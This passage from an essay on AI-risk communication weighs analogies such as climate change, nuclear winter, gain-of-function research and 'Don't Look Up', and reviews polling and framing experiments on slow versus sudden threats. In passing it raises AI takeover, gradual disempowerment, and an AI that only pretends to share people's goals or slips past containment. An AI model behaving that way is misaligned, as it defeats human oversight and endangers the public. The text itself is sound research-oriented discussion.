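CISAC prefers the comparison with nuclear winter because it worries that comparisons with nuclear war encourage all-or-nothing thinking, which it blames for some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests in countries that had taken no part in the war. CISAC sees the same kind of spreading disruption when AI fills the news with false stories, deepens political divisions and weakens trust.

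Nuclear winter, however, begins with a war, and the spread of false stories has no such beginning. In Kasirzadeh's account, the sudden shock also comes last rather than first. A listener who took the nuclear winter comparison literally would wait for a great explosion before worrying about its effects.

#### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, usually to learn what nature might produce. The danger is that the virus escapes. If cases double every three days, one infection becomes about 1,000 in a month and a million in two months, so a health ministry that waits until hospitals are full will act too late.

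This comparison fits a fast loss of control better than climate change does. A few laboratories do the work deliberately, and many of the people involved believe they are making the world safer. It also explains why a small accident deserves attention even if nobody is hurt.

But a virus cannot notice a quarantine and look for a way around it, as a capable AI might. People also have a well-tested response to viruses in vaccines. COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, and a listener who remembers that may expect someone to invent the equivalent for AI. The virus comparison also does little to explain gradual disempowerment, in which companies release AI on purpose and customers welcome it.

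A comparison works better when the speaker uses it to make a single point. She might say that it is fine for millions of hobbyists to invent programming languages but not new viruses, to show that some technologies need tighter control than others. She still has to explain why advanced AI is one of them, and it would be a mistake to copy the rules for virus laboratories without checking whether they suit software.

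#### The comet in "Don't Look Up"

In Adam McKay's film *Don't Look Up* (2021), two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy almost all life on Earth in about six months. The president stalls, then calls off a mission to deflect the comet because a technology billionaire wants to mine it. McKay meant the story as an allegory of climate change. In a 2023 essay for TIME, the physicist Max Tegmark applied the story to AI, with superintelligence in place of the comet.

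The comet badly misrepresents the pace of warming. It either hits the Earth or misses, on a day that astronomers can calculate, whereas warming does more damage with every fraction of a degree. People can build sea walls to adapt to warming, but nobody in the film can adapt to the comet or live through a milder version of it. The comet also comes from space, so nobody has to give up a car or close a power station to stop it.

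The comet in *Don't Look Up* approaches at about the right pace to represent a sudden AI takeover, but it gives much clearer warning. Anyone in the film who doubts the astronomers can eventually look up and see it. No comparable observation will show people that an AI is only pretending to share their goals, and Christiano can't calculate his 4% estimate the way astronomers calculate a comet's chance of impact from its orbit.

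The film can serve both the climate and AI causes because it is mostly about people who ignore experts and a businessman who profits from the delay, and both debates include such people. A speaker can use the comet to complain about denial of either danger, as long as she doesn't also use it to say how fast the danger will arrive.

None of the four substitutes describes a world in which people slowly lose influence while their lives improve. A comparison to petrol or viruses might suit someone who expects a sudden takeover, but it would give the wrong pace for gradual disempowerment, which climate change gets roughly right.

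### Doing without analogies

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett would prefer that people mostly stop using analogies to argue about AI risk. He thinks audiences mistake them for evidence and speakers choose them for the feelings they produce. The researcher Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is small but tear off your face when it grows up. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, which people also raise and which seldom attacks its owner.

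A speaker could compare AI to the hole in the ozone layer instead of climate change. It was also a global problem caused by profitable products, but scientists reported the hole in 1985 and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. Which comparison a speaker chooses will depend on whether they want to warn that cooperation can fail or encourage governments to cooperate, and listeners can't learn from either one how governments will treat AI.

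Barnett also thinks that an analogy leaves people with a detailed but false picture, even when the speaker meant to make only a small point. He wants speakers to give their reasons directly and to use analogies only to explain a single idea. He doesn't object that the usual comparisons make AI sound too slow. In the future he describes, progress is incremental, AI systems fit into society, and regulation increases as their effects grow. Someone who expected a sudden takeover could disagree with nearly all of that description and still share his dislike of analogies.

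The main reply to Barnett is that nobody can explain anything without analogies, because people understand new things through old ones. Even saying that AI runs on computer chips makes a listener think of other things that run on chips, such as her phone. That helps her understand that AI is software, but it may also lead her to assume that AI does only what its owner tells it and that she could always switch it off.

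Another objection is that Barnett's own forecast relies on the same kind of thinking. He calls it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, which treats progress as movement along a line without explaining what keeps it there. An explicit comparison at least lets listeners see what the speaker is relying on and object to it.

These replies show that speakers can't avoid familiar ideas altogether, but they don't justify saying only that "AI is like climate change". Barnett accepts analogies that explain one thing, and his critics accept that every analogy misleads if people take it too far. Both could accept the comparison from a speaker who said which similarity she meant and gave a separate reason to believe it was real.

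Comparing a single number leaves a listener even less to guess about what she is being asked to accept. Abrams and colleagues point out that European rules require insurers to hold enough money to keep their chance of failing in any year to 0.5%. Christiano's September estimate of a 4% chance of losing control of AI within a year is eight times that. The comparison doesn't describe what AI is like, and it is only as reliable as his estimate.

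### One sentence rewritten three ways

Suppose a minister plans to say, "AI is the new climate change, and the world must act before it is too late." Her listeners could draw almost any conclusion about how fast the danger is coming, including that they have until 2050.

If she only means cooperation, she could say:

> "As with climate change, no country can deal with the risks of AI alone, and governments have been slow to agree on what to do."

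This is accurate and unlikely to suggest that AI has billions of emitters. But it doesn't mention pace, so a listener who thinks of climate change as slow may still think of AI that way.

She could add a statement about speed:

> "As with climate change, governments have been slow to agree on what to do about AI, but people could lose control of AI within months, so we can't spend decades negotiating."

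The listener now knows where the comparison stops holding, and the minister has made a claim she must be ready to defend. If she expects gradual disempowerment instead, she could say that people may lose their influence over many years and be unable to regain it once they notice.

Without the analogy, she might say:

> "Companies are racing to build AI systems they may not be able to control. If one of those systems tried to seize power, we might have only weeks to stop it, so governments should agree on limits now."

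This version takes longer to say and gives the listener nothing familiar to relate it to, but it states the danger and why it is urgent. It still contains a comparison, since "racing" likens the companies to runners and may leave a listener wondering what the winner gets.

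## How people respond to slow and sudden threats

A minister who says that people could lose control of AI within weeks expects a fast danger to move her listeners more than a slow one. Critics of the climate comparison expect the same, and they also assume that people think of climate change as slow. Pollsters and psychologists have collected evidence on both points, but it concerns the climate, diseases and accidents. They didn't ask what people conclude when someone compares AI to any of these.

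### Do people think climate change is slow?

*Climate change* (2026), from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, reports on a poll question that comes close to testing this. Respondents chose one of three statements about global warming. In 2026, 35% of Australians agreed that "its effects will be gradual, so we can deal with the problem gradually", through cheap measures. Another 49% wanted to act now even at significant cost, and 16% wanted to avoid any cost until they were sure warming was a problem.

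About a third of Australians therefore agree that a slow problem calls for a slow response, which is the inference that critics of the comparison fear. The share who think of warming as slow is probably higher, because the statement that describes its effects as gradual also calls for cheap measures. Someone who expects gradual effects but wants expensive action now has to choose the statement about acting now.

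The Lowy Institute found that the share choosing the gradual answer rose from 24% in 2006 to 45% in 2012, when it was the most popular of the three answers. It then fell to 28% by 2019 before rising again. The pace of warming can't explain these swings, so people must be responding partly to something else.

In the United States, views on how quickly to address climate change depend heavily on party loyalty. When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans a similar question in 2024, 73% of Democrats but only 13% of Republicans wanted immediate action despite the cost. Another 52% of Republicans preferred gradual, cheap steps, saying the effects would be gradual. Some may have chosen those steps because they really expected gradual effects, but others may have already disliked expensive climate policy and called the problem gradual to make a cheap response sound sensible.

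According to George Mason University's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 16% of Americans think global warming isn't happening. If they hear that AI risk is like climate change, they may conclude that it is another false alarm, which is a worse misunderstanding than thinking the danger is slow.

People who expect harm tend to expect more of it for others than for themselves. For *American Understanding of Climate Change* (2024), the research institute Resources for the Future and a group at Stanford University asked Americans how much warming would hurt them and how much it would hurt future generations. The polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 Americans about both in March 2026 and published the answers in *Half of Americans expect personal harm from climate change* and *Nearly half of Americans say climate change will harm future generations*.

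| Expected harm | To themselves | To future generations |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate amount, Resources for the Future | 55% | 77% |
| At least a moderate amount, Verasight | 51% | 65% |
| A great deal, Verasight | 18% | 46% |

Resources for the Future considers this gap consistent with people expecting the effects to appear gradually over the coming decades. That is reasonable, but there are other explanations. An 85-year-old woman could expect warming to speed up sharply next decade and still say that it will hurt her grandchildren more than it hurts her. People may also be optimistic about their own lives.

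Most people also don't think of the harm as far away. In the same survey, 73% of Americans said they had already observed effects of global warming. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 68% of Democrats thought climate change was harming people in the United States a great deal or quite a bit.

The objection's first step, that listeners picture climate harm as slow, visible and survivable, is therefore true of many people but far from all. The evidence is strongest for "visible", while a large minority see the harm as slow. Most people probably see it as survivable for themselves, since only 18% of the Americans in the Verasight survey expected it to harm them a great deal.

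### Getting used to unusual weather

A slow change can also escape notice because people's idea of what is normal changes with it. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how long this takes. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States, written between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many mentioned the weather in each county each week. They assumed that people talk about weather when they find it unusual.

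The researchers then compared the temperature in each place with its average for the same week in the 1980s. People talked more about the weather during unusually cold weeks in cold places and during unusually hot weeks in hot, humid places. But after about five years of the same unusual temperatures, people no longer remarked on them. They judged what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

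If a town warms steadily by 0.05°C a year, it will be 3°C hotter after 60 years. But a resident who compares this summer with those of about four years ago is looking for a difference of only 0.2°C, which is too small to notice amid the ordinary variation in weather. Moore and colleagues ran a similar calculation for the United States under very high emissions, and estimated that the country would seem cooler than people expected in 26% of years this century.

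Extreme temperatures kept lowering people's moods even after people had got used to them and stopped talking about them. The researchers used software to score the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. These posts were gloomier in extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of exposure.

The mood of a Twitter post is a crude measure of harm, and the results for hot weather were less precise than those for cold. Moore and colleagues also studied only average temperatures. They think people may be slower to get used to storms, floods and fires, which do more damage and are harder to ignore.

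Their result supports those who are alarmed by the prospect of gradual harm from AI. Benjamin Todd thought gradual disempowerment could take five to ten years, about as long as people needed to get used to strange weather. If people judge their own influence in the same way, a citizen in the tenth year of the decline will compare her influence with what it was in the sixth and see little difference. But nobody has measured whether they do, and losing a job is easier to notice than an unusually warm week.

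### Temperatures and frozen lakes

How people learn about a slow change can make it look sudden. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues showed Americans a record of 80 winters in an imaginary town called Townsville, where people skate on the lake.

Half of the participants saw a graph of the town's average winter temperatures, and the other half saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends, and the underlying change was gradual in both.

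The 766 people in the final sample rated, from 1 to 10, how much climate change had affected the town. Those who saw the lake graph gave an average rating of 7.5, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The lake-graph group also thought the temperature had changed more, by 7.3 to 6.6, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The difference remained when the researchers repeated the experiment with 440 people, and again when they added a trend line to the temperatures so that nobody would miss the rise.

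In a second experiment, 392 people (after exclusions) judged whether there was a point at which the pattern clearly changed. There was no such point, but 73% of those who saw the lake graph thought there was, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. People who thought there was one also rated the effect of climate change higher, at about 7.7 compared with 6.7 for those who didn't.

Liu and colleagues explain this through the scatter in the data. Temperatures vary from year to year, so a mild winter early in the record and a cold one near the end make the rise look like ordinary variation. A lake either freezes or doesn't, so if it froze in most of the early winters and few of the late ones, people can easily imagine a year in which everything changed. The researchers also used a statistical model to search for such a year and found sharper breaks in the lake records than in the temperatures,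 so the mistake may come from the data as much as from carelessness.

A further experiment tested whether people just care more about skating than about degrees. Its 200 participants saw the same yes-or-no graphs, labeled either "froze" and "did not freeze" or with temperatures above or below 29°F. The more emotional freezing labels made some difference when the trend was unclear, but both sets of labels had about the same effect when it was clear. A version with five real lakes and 235 people also gave results similar to those for Townsville, at 7.8 for the lake graphs and 6.7 for the temperature graphs.

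These are good experiments, but they have limited bearing on the climate comparison. Both groups looked at a slow change, so the experiments don't compare slow harm with fast harm. The participants spent about two minutes on the task and rated the effect on a town they didn't live in. They didn't say how worried they were or what they would give up to prevent the change. Even the people who saw only a gradual rise in temperature were hardly indifferent, since they rated its effect 6.6 out of 10.

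The experiments suggest that a speaker can make a slow danger look more serious without changing the facts. For example, an AI company could report that its models' average score on a set of hacking tests rose from 50% to 60% to 70%, or that no model could break into a particular practice network in spring but one could in autumn. If people respond to AI news as they did to the graphs in these experiments, the second report will worry them more. It may also convince them that progress jumped suddenly when it was steady.

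A speaker who wants people to understand the pace of AI should therefore be careful with such milestones. The lake did stop freezing in most winters, and the model did break into the network. But people think they see an abrupt change that isn't in the record, and someone who later learns that progress was smooth may feel misled by the speaker.

### Why people think they can wait

Sterman and Booth Sweeney's *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (2007) starts from an apparent contradiction in surveys of Americans. Most thought climate change posed serious risks, but they were also content to put off large cuts in emissions until there was more evidence of harm. Waiting makes sense if people can undo the harm quickly once they see it. A cook can wait until a pan begins to boil over because turning down the gas works within seconds.

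The atmosphere responds much more slowly because greenhouse gases build up in it much as water does in a bath. If 10 litres of water a minute run into the bath and 5 drain out, turning the tap down to 7 only slows the rise in the water level. The level stops rising when the tap is down to 5. When Sterman and Booth Sweeney were writing, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them.

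The researchers tested whether graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology understood that greenhouse gas keeps building up in the air as long as emissions exceed removals. Most thought the amount could level off anyway, which is like thinking a bath will stop filling while more water runs in than drains out. Many of these students had technical training, so the general public is unlikely to do better.

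Sterman and Booth Sweeney suggest that people may support waiting because of this mistake, not because they care little about the future. If so, expecting slow harm is only part of the trouble. The more damaging belief is that the problem can be reversed soon after someone decides to reverse it. A person who believes this might also wait and see about a fast danger.

An official may make a similar mistake about AI if she assumes that engineers can always switch a system off as soon as it misbehaves. She could assume this without ever hearing the climate comparison, so dropping the comparison won't correct her.

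### Fear of many deaths at once

People fear plane crashes, epidemics and nuclear power accidents much more than road accidents and medical errors, which kill people steadily. Researchers call the first kind of danger a dread risk, meaning one that could kill many people at once.

In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) studied how this fear depends on the number of deaths. They told participants that a disease, a cloud of poisonous fumes or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their own town within a week. Each participant saw only one number and rated their fear from 0 to 10.

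Among 83 Spanish students who read about the disease, those who expected 100 deaths were on average 1.4 points more afraid than those who expected 10. But those who expected 1,000 deaths were no more afraid than those who expected 100. The researchers found the same pattern with the fumes and the earthquake, and with participants in Germany and the United States. Some groups were small, and two experiments divided only 30 people among the three death tolls.

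The participants could tell the numbers apart, since losing 1,000 euros upset them clearly more than losing 100. When the researchers asked two groups of Americans how many deaths would make them as afraid as they could be, the median answer in each group was 100.

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero think this is because most people keep in regular touch with no more than about 100 others. In the distant past, losing everyone you knew could mean facing hunger and predators alone, and further deaths among strangers would not have made your position worse. Participants in one experiment had a median of 77 people in their social circles, which is consistent with this explanation. But the size of a person's circle was only weakly linked to the number of deaths that frightened them most, so the explanation is less certain than the pattern.

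If the pattern continues beyond 1,000, a warning that AI could kill eight billion people may frighten listeners little more than a warning that an AI-designed disease would kill a hundred people in their town. Fear that stops growing at such a low number is a poor guide to how much a danger matters. This is also a problem for all four positions on the climate comparison, because both a sudden takeover and a slow collapse would involve numbers far above the point where these participants' fear stopped growing.

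The experiments don't show that people fear sudden deaths more than the same number of deaths spread over years, because every death in them happened within a week. Comparing planes with cars doesn't show this either. A person might fear flying more than driving because she feels in control of her car but has to trust a pilot she can't see, or because she drives every day and is used to it.

There can also be good reasons to fear sudden losses more. A remote island that loses one of its 12 nurses each year can train a replacement each time. If all 12 die in the same ferry accident, nobody is left to treat patients or teach new nurses, so the island may not recover, even though it would have lost as many nurses over 12 years. An AI takeover would be an extreme case, since people would have no time to replace anything that failed.

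### Sudden disasters and settled opinions

Resources for the Future and its partners at Stanford have surveyed Americans about climate change since 1997. The surveys found that Hurricane Katrina, Hurricane Sandy and the wildfires in the western states had no effect on opinion, either soon afterwards or in the long run. Many observers had expected these disasters to convince doubters, and they should have made people more worried if sudden harm changes minds more easily than slow harm. In 2024, just after the warmest year on record, 75% of Americans thought the world had probably been warming over the past century, compared with 83% in 2020.

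These figures should worry anyone who relies on a warning shot to alert people to AI risk. A disaster changes opinion about its cause only if people agree on what the cause was, and people can doubt that climate change caused a hurricane because hurricanes also happened before the climate changed. An AI incident is easier to attribute. The attack on Hugging Face could not be put down to natural causes, but people still disagreed about what it showed.

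A disaster can still affect policy without changing anyone's mind. Moore and colleagues point out that governments tend to adopt new policies in short periods when the public is paying attention. Resources for the Future reported that in 2024, 78% of Americans already wanted their government to do at least a moderate amount about global warming, but only 21% considered the issue extremely important to them personally. A flood might make global warming the top news story for a month, which could be enough to pass a law that most voters had favoured for years.

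Slow harm seldom gets as much news coverage as a sudden disaster. An earthquake happens on a particular day and leaves ruins for reporters to film. A famine may kill more people, but it builds over months, and there may be no single day on which it becomes news. Similarly, an AI that broke into a bank would probably get more coverage than a decade in which banks gradually handed decisions over to AI, even if the handover did more to weaken human control.

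### Alarming enough to act on, but still believable

This makes it hard to warn people about AI. Listeners who hear about a slow danger may get used to it or decide that they can deal with it later, while those who hear about a sudden one may be frightened for a moment and then decide that it sounds like a film.

YouGov found a similar pattern in Americans' predictions about climate change. Between 56% and 58% thought it likely that climate change would drown cities, displace large numbers of people or seriously damage the world economy, but only a quarter thought it likely to cause human extinction. They may be right to make that distinction, since extinction is a much stronger claim. But a speaker who warns of extinction from AI has to persuade listeners of that stronger claim before fear can lead them to act.

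A threat described as sudden can be harder to take seriously because it sounds like fiction. In the film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), ocean currents fail and a new ice age covers the northern hemisphere within days. The film can leave viewers more worried about the climate but also more inclined to think that abrupt climate change happens only in films. People who hear that AI could take over the world in an afternoon might react the same way, because that is also a familiar film plot.

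Warnings about tipping points are one way to avoid making a danger sound too slow, because they combine a slow build-up that people can already observe with a sudden loss that they might still prevent. Liu and colleagues similarly recommend that people who warn about the climate name a clear threshold of unacceptable conditions, rather than only report that things are getting gradually worse. Their experiments give this some support, since people who believed they had seen an abrupt change also thought the harm was greater. But the participants were looking at past changes in a graph, not hearing a warning about a threshold that nobody has crossed yet.

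Warning people about a threshold can also backfire once the world crosses it. Many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as the point where disaster would strike. If the world passes it and life goes on much as before, some of them will conclude that the warning was false and others that it is too late to act. Someone who warns that humanity will lose control of AI once it can do all the work of AI researchers takes the same risk. If AI reaches that point and nothing visible happens, people will be less likely to listen to that person's next warning, even though a loss of control might take a few more months or be hard to see at first.

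A warning about AI is easier to believe when the speaker can point to something that has already happened. Before July 2026, a listener might have dismissed the idea of hundreds of AI agents working together to break into a company as science fiction. Since then, speakers have been able to describe a real attack and explain what a more capable group of agents might do. Listeners still have to accept that extrapolation, but they no longer have to imagine the whole scenario.

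### From the climate to AI

Most of this evidence is about changes that people either lived through, such as heat, or saw on a graph. Someone who hears that AI risk is like climate change has only that sentence and her existing beliefs about both subjects. Moore and colleagues' findings don't show whether she will apply her experience of warm winters to a claim about AI.

People may also get used to AI at a different pace than they get used to the weather. If their idea of normal AI comes from several years ago, AI that improves greatly every year will keep surprising them, so they would adjust to it less easily than to the climate and be more likely to stay alert. But people can read about a new model every few weeks and use it the same day, so they may get used to such news far faster than to hot summers.

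Attitudes toward climate change that have nothing to do with its pace could carry over to AI more easily than a sense of slowness. American opinion on climate change follows party lines so closely that a Republican who hears "AI is the new climate change" may take AI risk for a Democratic cause. He might then oppose limits on AI even if he believed that an AI takeover could happen in a week. Adding a sentence about speed to the comparison wouldn't fix this.

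The evidence is also weakest for the two claims the objection depends on. The first is that hearing the comparison makes people expect slower harm from AI, and the second is that expecting slower harm makes them more willing to wait. The Australian and American polls are relevant to the second, since a third of Australians and half of Republicans endorse a gradual response to gradual effects. But those polls combined the belief and the policy in a single answer, so they can't show that one leads to the other.

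A fairly simple experiment could test whether the comparison makes the danger seem slower and whether it makes people more willing to wait. Researchers would give two randomly assigned groups the same warning about AI, but also tell one group that the danger is like climate change. Everyone would then estimate the time between the first clear signs of trouble and the worst of the harm, and say whether there would be time to fix the problem. They would also choose between strict limits on AI this year and waiting for more evidence. If the comparison lengthened people's estimates but didn't change their policy choices, it would have given them a wrong idea of the pace without making them more willing to wait.

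## What experiments show about analogies and AI risk messages

To test whether a comparison changes what people believe, researchers have to vary only the comparison in a text and see whether readers' answers differ. Psychologists have done this with descriptions of crime and climate change.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known of these experiments concern Addison, an imaginary city where crime is rising. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report of mostly crime statistics. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

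Of the students who read about crime as a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about it as a virus. The rest mostly wanted reforms, such as better schools or less poverty. In a separate survey, people said they would hunt and cage a real beast, but would look for the source of a real virus and stop it spreading. The students seem to have reasoned about crime in the same way. Critics of the climate comparison fear that it will similarly lead people to think we have decades to deal with AI risk.

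A single word was enough to produce the difference. When the researchers left only one beast or virus word in the crime report and tested 253 people online, 71% of the beast group and 54% of the virus group proposed enforcement. But the word had this effect only when it described crime. When participants only thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report that contained neither word, the two groups gave almost identical answers.

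The position of the metaphor may matter too. In another version, participants chose which part of the problem to investigate. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose the police or prisons. The metaphor had no effect when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think people use an early metaphor to interpret whatever follows, though they tested the two positions in separate experiments with fewer than 200 people each. If they are right, the climate comparison will influence how an audience hears a speech if it comes at the start, but may change little if it comes at the end.

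Only 3% of the students recognized that the metaphor had influenced their answer. Most credited the statistics, which were the same in both reports. Researchers would therefore learn very little by asking listeners whether the climate comparison made them think of AI as slow.

### A dispute over neighbourhood watch

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found that the metaphors also affected which policies people chose from a list. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning*, repeated that version four times and added a third report, which simply called crime a "problem". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments.

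In the largest experiment, with 1,026 Americans, the average number of each person's two favourite policies that involved enforcement was 1.05 for the beast report, 1.09 for the virus report and 1.10 for the plain one.

Reading about crime at all made more difference than the choice of word. In two of the experiments, participants also ranked the policies before reading the report, and the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in one and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the other. Part of the rise may be due to a difference in the questions, since the first asked about big cities in general and the second about the city in the report. Still, the result suggests that the choice of comparison for AI may matter less than the rest of the message.

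Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that Steen and colleagues had misclassified one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch. People had rated it slightly closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform in 2014. Counting it as reform, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect in both the largest earlier experiment and a new one of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of the beast group and 29.6% of the virus group chose enforcement.

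This is weak support for the original finding. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified the policy after Steen and colleagues had published their results, and the combined data pointed the other way under the old classification. A gap of 4.4 percentage points in a sample of 876 would arise by chance about one time in six. It was statistically significant only in a model that adjusted for other differences between participants, such as sex and political party.

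Another of their experiments avoids the problem by offering 521 people only two policies, police patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. This 7.6-point gap is less than half the 2011 gap, although people wrote their own answers in that study. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had also claimed in 2011 that a metaphor could divide people more than party loyalty did. In the new experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

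### "Is" and "is like"

Most people who make the climate comparison say AI is *like* climate change, which is weaker than saying crime *is* a virus. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* (Christmann and Göhring, 2016) tested both wordings on 115 students and graduates.

They concluded that people's answers depended on whether crime was compared to a beast or a virus, but not on whether the comparison used "is" or "is like". Both conclusions are shaky. The difference between beast and virus was statistically significant only when they left out the quarter of answers that mixed enforcement and reform equally and used a lenient test that looked for an effect in one direction. The difference appeared among people who read that crime "is" a beast or a virus, but not among those who read that it "is like" one. Each group had fewer than 30 people,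 which is too few to tell whether "like" weakens a comparison.

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined political experiments with 34,783 participants in total and found evidence that metaphors have some effect on beliefs and attitudes. The effect was larger when a metaphor shaped how a text presented its whole subject, as when a journalist covers an election as a contest, than when it appeared only in particular words. A speech that discusses AI throughout in terms of targets, summits and adaptation might therefore make the danger seem slower than a single mention of climate change would.

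A metaphor may also matter more when the subject is unfamiliar. Steen and colleagues suggest that their participants may not have needed the metaphor of a beast or a virus to understand crime. Few people have a clear idea of what losing control of AI would involve, so they may rely more on a speaker's comparison. The effect might therefore be larger than in the later crime experiments, but this is an untested guess.

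### War and race metaphors for climate change

An experiment on climate change bears more directly on urgency. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, gave Americans a short article about cutting carbon emissions. One version called the effort a war against climate change, another called it a race, and a third used neither metaphor. The Conversation's *Communicating climate change* reports 3,000 participants.

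Those who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and were more willing to save energy and other resources. This is surprising if urgency depends mainly on speed, because a race is about speed and a war can last for decades. Perhaps "war" makes people think of an enemy and of people dying, while "race" makes them think of sport. Choosing a comparison only because it sounds fast may therefore fail to make people hurry.

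Flusberg and colleagues also varied whether the targets for cutting emissions were in the near or distant future, and the war metaphor had its advantage in both cases. But people who read the version with no metaphor tended to fall between the other two groups, so the war metaphor had less of an advantage over plain language than over the race metaphor.

Lancaster University's *The climate battle in America* describes an experiment in which war metaphors made both Republicans and Democrats more anxious about climate change. The increase in anxiety was greater among Republicans, but Democrats were more likely to change their attitudes and become willing to act. If people responded to AI in the same way, a frightening comparison could alarm an audience without winning any support for a law.

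### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested critics' common claim that focusing on extinction draws attention away from harms AI already does. They ran three online experiments in which over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of the risks from AI, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities.

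People remained concerned about present problems even after reading dramatic warnings. Hoes wrote in a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* that people consistently put present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of "sci-fi doom". Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

This result should reassure a speaker who wants to warn about both a sudden takeover and slower harms, since alarm about one doesn't seem to reduce concern about the other. It is less reassuring for gradual disempowerment. People can already see biased software and fake videos, but a gradual loss of influence over the state is mostly a forecast, so concern about it may be easier to displace.

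### Jobs and children ahead of extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise public support for AI regulation.

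The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary says it did worst in every demographic group.

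Trippenbach and colleagues take this as evidence that "diffuse or long-term threats" fail to hold people's attention. But they didn't test the effect of pace, and losing a job differs from extinction in many other ways. It is more familiar, easier to believe, and easier for people to picture happening to them. Job losses are also among the slow harms that Kasirzadeh worries about, so the result suggests that a slow harm can move people if it affects their own lives, which is encouraging for those who are alarmed by the prospect of gradual harm from AI.

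The method can only rank messages against each other. If all 18 persuaded between 10% and 12% of readers to sign a petition, one would still come last. To find out whether messages about extinction put people off or just persuade fewer of them than other messages do, the researchers would need a group that saw no message. Each theme also had only three messages, a small sample, and a single one, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", pulled down the average for mental health.

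People may also choose a message in a survey without acting on it. In the foundation's focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw losing one to AI as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate growth that feeds on itself, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. These explanations come from earlier psychology research, and the team's message test doesn't show which of them apply.

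The third explanation may give speakers a reason to use the climate comparison. The researchers argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected viewers partly because many remembered the Second World War. Most Americans say they have already seen the effects of global warming, so comparing AI to it may make AI seem less remote. In the foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI as a less important problem than climate change. For a listener who shares that ranking, the comparison could make the danger from AI seem slower but more important.

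### How to test the climate comparison

None of these researchers set out to test whether comparing AI to climate change makes the danger sound slow, or whether people respond differently to a sudden AI catastrophe and a gradual one. Comparing two groups, with and without the climate comparison, would address only the first question. Four messages, assigned at random, could address both:

- **No analogy:** "AI is a serious danger. People could lose control of it, and the results could be disastrous."
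- **Climate:** "AI is a danger like climate change. People could lose control of it, and the results could be disastrous."
- **Nuclear:** "AI is a danger like nuclear war. People could lose control of it, and the results could be disastrous."
- **Climate and speed:** "AI is a danger like climate change. People could lose control of it within months, and the results could be disastrous."

A fifth message would be worth the extra cost: "AI is a serious danger. People could lose control of it within months, and the results could be disastrous." The researchers would need it to tell whether the climate comparison weakens the statement about speed. They could also use it to test whether hearing that the danger is fast, without an analogy, makes people want governments to act sooner.

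The comparison comes first in each message because Thibodeau and Boroditsky found no effect when it came last. They also warn that replacing a metaphor with a plain word is never perfectly neutral, since it can change how severe or vivid a problem sounds. The researchers should therefore check beforehand that "serious" doesn't make AI sound much milder or more frightening than the comparisons do.

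Participants would estimate the pace of the harm, whether people would notice the first signs in time, and how far society could limit the damage once it was under way. Two further questions would measure support for early action, one on limits to building more powerful AI and the other on preparations such as better security for hospitals and power grids. Narayanan and Kapoor favour the preparations but oppose many of the limits, so a single question about "action" would not show where they disagree with others.

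### How many people it would need

Small experiments are one reason the dispute about beasts and viruses lasted so long. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 697.

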